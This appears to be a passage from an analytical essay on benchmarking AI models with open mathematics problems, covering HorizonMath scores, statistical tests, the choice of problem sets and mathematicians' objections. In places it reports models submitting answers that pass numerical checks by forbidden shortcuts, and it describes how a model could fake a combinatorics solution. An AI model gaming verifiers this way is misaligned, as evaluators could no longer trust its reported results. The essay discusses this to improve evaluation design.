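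Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. In the pilot, Epoch AI gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think in their web apps. The models could generally solve the variants with known solutions, but on the open problems they sometimes tried numerical optimization where a new idea was probably needed, or identified the problem as open and stopped. The later harness gave each run up to a million output tokens and tools to run code and search the web. A success in this harness after a failure in the web app could come from the extra elicitation effort, a better model or both.

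Testers can separate them by giving the older model the harness and budget that worked for the newer one, and enough attempts to put a useful upper limit on its success rate. Four failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as about 50%, while a hundred would rule out anything above about 3%.

### HorizonMath

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar benchmark, HorizonMath, and does publish scores. AI agents searched the literature for problems, and human experts narrowed down the list. Of the 113 problems, 10 are already solved and are used for calibration. The researchers graded the 103 unsolved problems by difficulty, from Level 1 (likely solvable with known techniques) to Level 3 (a major breakthrough). Anyone can download the verifiers.

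Many of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only approximate. One of them concerns an integral of about 1.77425. The prompt gives only the first few digits so that a model can't easily fit a formula to the value, but the verifier compares up to 20. GPT-5.4 Pro found

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the reference value to 140 digits. Other problems ask for an object that beats a published record or one that nobody has found, such as three 10-by-10 Latin squares that are orthogonal to each other.

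A model could pass the numerical check by writing a program that just calculates the integral, so a language model also inspects each answer for forbidden methods. The last column of the table counts answers that passed the numerical check but failed this inspection.

| Model | Calibration problems solved (of 10) | Unsolved problems solved (of 103) | Rejected for method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
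| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 | Not reported |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Without the inspector, GPT-5.4 Pro would have beaten its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, by 51 to 29. A program checks the numbers, but the ranking also depends on the inspector, which Wang and colleagues admit can make mistakes in both directions. Experts verified all six solutions to unsolved problems, three at Level 1 and three at Level 2.

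HorizonMath can distinguish Sol Max from the six models that solved none of its unsolved problems, because a 6–0 result gives p = 0.031 on the sign test. But it can't reliably rank Sol Max against GPT-5.4 Pro. Sol Max solved all three of the unsolved problems that the older model solved, plus three more. Even if it also solved the same five calibration problems, the result would be only 5–0 (p = 0.0625). The unsolved problems also don't show how the six models that solved none of them compare with each other.

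### The argument for a frontier set

The argument for comparing two models on a frontier set has four premises:

1. Both models solve nearly everything in easier sets.
2. The stronger model can solve some of the frontier problems that the weaker one can't.
3. Testers can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
4. Both models get the same number of attempts and the same budget.

If all four conditions hold, the frontier set will contain problems, missing from the easier sets, that only one of the two models solves. The stronger model will tend to be the one that solves them.

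A frontier set can easily be the worse choice when less difficult sets are not saturated. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised Tier 4, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. On 41 private problems, that is a lead of about five problems, which is suggestive but not significant. Both models scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, a much harder set.

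If every problem is too hard for the models, they all score zero. The sign test can give a significant result only if the stronger model solves at least six problems that the weaker one fails. Testers can't know in advance whether a set contains that many such problems, but they can first try a few of its problems with a larger budget than the main test allows, and choose an easier set if the models solve none of them.

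Accurate checking matters more on a frontier set because there are few true successes. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 3% of incorrect answers. If a model solves 3 of 100 frontier problems, the checker will add about three false successes, which will make up about half the model's score. If the model solves 50 of 100 easier problems, the same checker will add only one or two false successes to the 50 real ones.

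Some problems are hard to check even by machine. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 open problems that mostly ask what the coefficients of certain polynomials count. A model could cheat by dividing the objects into groups of the right sizes and numbering the groups. Its answer would always match the coefficients without explaining them, so even a Lean proof of the match would not make it a solution. The paper's checking program therefore only filters out wrong answers. A language model then judges whether the proposed rule is natural, and a mathematician has to make the final decision.

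Unequal numbers of attempts also distort a comparison more on very hard problems than on easy ones. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, ten independent attempts raise that chance to 18%, whereas a 90% chance can rise only to nearly 100%. On very hard problems, a company that makes ten times as many attempts can therefore score about nine times as high as another company with an equally good model.

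### Matching the set to the question

Ranking two leading models requires all four premises, and the existing frontier sets rarely satisfy them. Astra's lead on FrontierMath Erdős is only 2–0, and FrontierMath: Open Problems has no scores to compare. For the best models of late 2026, a large set of moderately difficult open problems, such as OEIS Open, is probably a better choice. The newest models with published scores on it solve about 44%, so two leading models should each solve some problems that the other misses. New batches of unpublished problems also work if they are large enough.

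A frontier set is usually a poor choice for a weaker or open-weight model. All four open-weight models scored zero on HorizonMath's unsolved problems, and the open-weight entrant in First Proof also scored zero. HorizonMath's ten calibration problems showed a hint of progress, since Kimi K2.6 solved one and its successor K3 solved three. A set that was at the frontier a year earlier is often about the right difficulty. For example, FrontierMath's tiers are still useful for comparing models that solve half the problems in them, provided the solutions haven't leaked into the training data.

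To measure how fast the number of tokens needed for a given ability is falling, testers need problems that both the older and the newer model solve. On a frontier set, tokens per solved problem also depends on how many problems each model solves. GPT-5.4 Pro used 573,000 output tokens per solved problem on HorizonMath, and GPT-5.6 Sol Max used 322,000, or 44% fewer. But Sol Max used only 9% fewer tokens per attempt, and the rest of the drop came from solving 13 problems instead of 8. On a saturated set, where both models solve nearly every problem, the difference in tokens per solved problem would come almost entirely from efficiency.

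A benchmark that no longer ranks the best models can still show how much cheaper they are becoming. According to Epoch AI research summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Costs for open problems are much less certain. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result in OpenAI's October release cost "very very roughly" $100 to $1,000, a range too wide to show even a fivefold fall.

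Detecting a first breakthrough is the best use of a frontier set. One correct solution is enough, and it doesn't matter whether easier sets are saturated or other models had the same budget. But the checking must be reliable, and mathematicians should have judged the problem's importance beforehand. Mathematicians did judge the importance of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems beforehand, and its verifiers are meant to make the checking reliable. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI's October results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models compiled that ranking.

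In the pilot, Epoch AI also stated in advance that a solution would be less impressive if a human had supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution, a company had run an enormous conventional search, or the verifier had accepted something weaker than the mathematicians wanted. Some of the problems require finding an object that breaks an existing record. Litt writes that such solutions can be judged only in retrospect, because a model may have done something new or merely scaled up existing ideas or computing power.

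### When graded difficulty is better

A set with problems of many difficulties is safer than one that is all easy or all at the frontier when testers don't know how able the next model will be, as is often the case, or want to compare strong and weak models on the same set. The table gives the expected number of discordant problems for four sets of 120 problems each, using the logistic model with a discrimination of 1. The two AI models in each pair differ in ability by half a unit, and their average ability is 0, 3 or 6.

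| Difficulty of the problems | Pair at 0 | Pair at 3 | Pair at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 61 | 11 | Under 1 |
| All at 3 | 11 | 61 | 11 |
| All at 6 | Under 1 | 11 | 61 |
| 40 each at 0, 3 and 6 | 24 | 28 | 24 |

A graded set remains useful whatever the two models' abilities, but it is never the best set for a given pair. A tester who already knows roughly how able both models are would do better to choose problems at that level. It takes about 64 discordant problems, meaning problems that only one of the two models solves, to make a half-unit lead significant. A graded set yields 24 of these per 120 problems, so it would need about 320 problems in total.

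FrontierMath has 338 problems in four tiers, but even the hardest tier is now too easy for the best models. Adding harder problems would extend its useful life, and keeping the easier ones would let testers compare new models with old ones. HorizonMath also grades its problems by difficulty, but its ten calibration problems are too few to compare the weaker models. FrontierMath: Open Problems grades its problems by significance, which doesn't guarantee a spread of difficulty.

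### The Fields medalists' objection

A frontier set made of famous open problems also has a drawback for mathematics. On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They say that companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

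The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding and a proxy for it. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught for years. Companies often announce AI solutions in a rush, without a proper account of the methods or of earlier work. The medalists write that without mathematicians willing to develop them, AI's ideas "would never become fully alive." They also fear that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could destroy the conditions that give rise to new ideas.

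Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign his fellow medalists' letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he argues that mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to call the second attitude wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free early access to its models but has never paid him.

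In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, expects the objections to look weaker over time. He argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that finding celebrated problems easy for machines would itself be a discovery. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the production of papers. Doğan thinks the medalists missed a chance to change those incentives. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, proposes one such change, which is to give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have traditionally earned.

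OpenAI has been consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to share its results. Its October release included procedures for correcting and citing the papers, but it also contained results on 372 problems, less than four weeks after the medalists had warned against mass production.

The objection is much weaker against comparisons that don't use open problems. First Proof's contributors have already solved their problems, so an AI solution takes nothing away from them. Evaluators can use solved problems to rank models, track weaker ones and measure costs. Only the search for a first breakthrough needs important open problems, and in that case it matters how the solutions are published. Epoch AI tells the mathematicians who proposed a problem when a model solves it, so that they can help explain the solution, and Barreto and Price can coauthor papers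 with Brian if they choose.

If, as the medalists argue, a solution no longer guarantees new insight, then a count of solved problems can't measure a model's insight. Bloom advises people who follow FrontierMath: Open Problems to read about the methods as well as the scorecard.

### From mathematics to general ability

A ranking of models on verifiable open problems may not hold even for the rest of mathematics. Models may be unusually good at finding concrete mathematical objects, and FrontierMath: Open Problems leans toward combinatorics and number theory, where verifiable open problems are easiest to find. Romik stresses that even solving a top-tier problem would not mean AI had surpassed humans at mathematical research as a whole.

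The Epoch Capabilities Index offers some evidence about other subjects. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall, and Lee reports that it set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but it trails Fable on software engineering. Someone who chose between the two by their mathematics scores would pick the weaker one for programming.

The index includes mathematics benchmarks, so Astra's overall lead does not independently confirm its lead in mathematics. A better test would compare the mathematics scores with an index built from the other benchmarks. The uncertainty of a two-point lead also matters. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and compares models directly.

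The size of the gap between models may carry over from one test to another even less well than their ranking does. For example, the open-weight entrant in First Proof seemed much further behind than open-weight models are on general benchmarks.

Mathematics is probably a better guide to general ability when the models compared are several generations apart than when they are rivals released in the same month. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so a model that is far ahead in mathematics is usually newer and ahead elsewhere. When two models are the same age, neither has the advantage of being newer, and their companies may have focused on different subjects.
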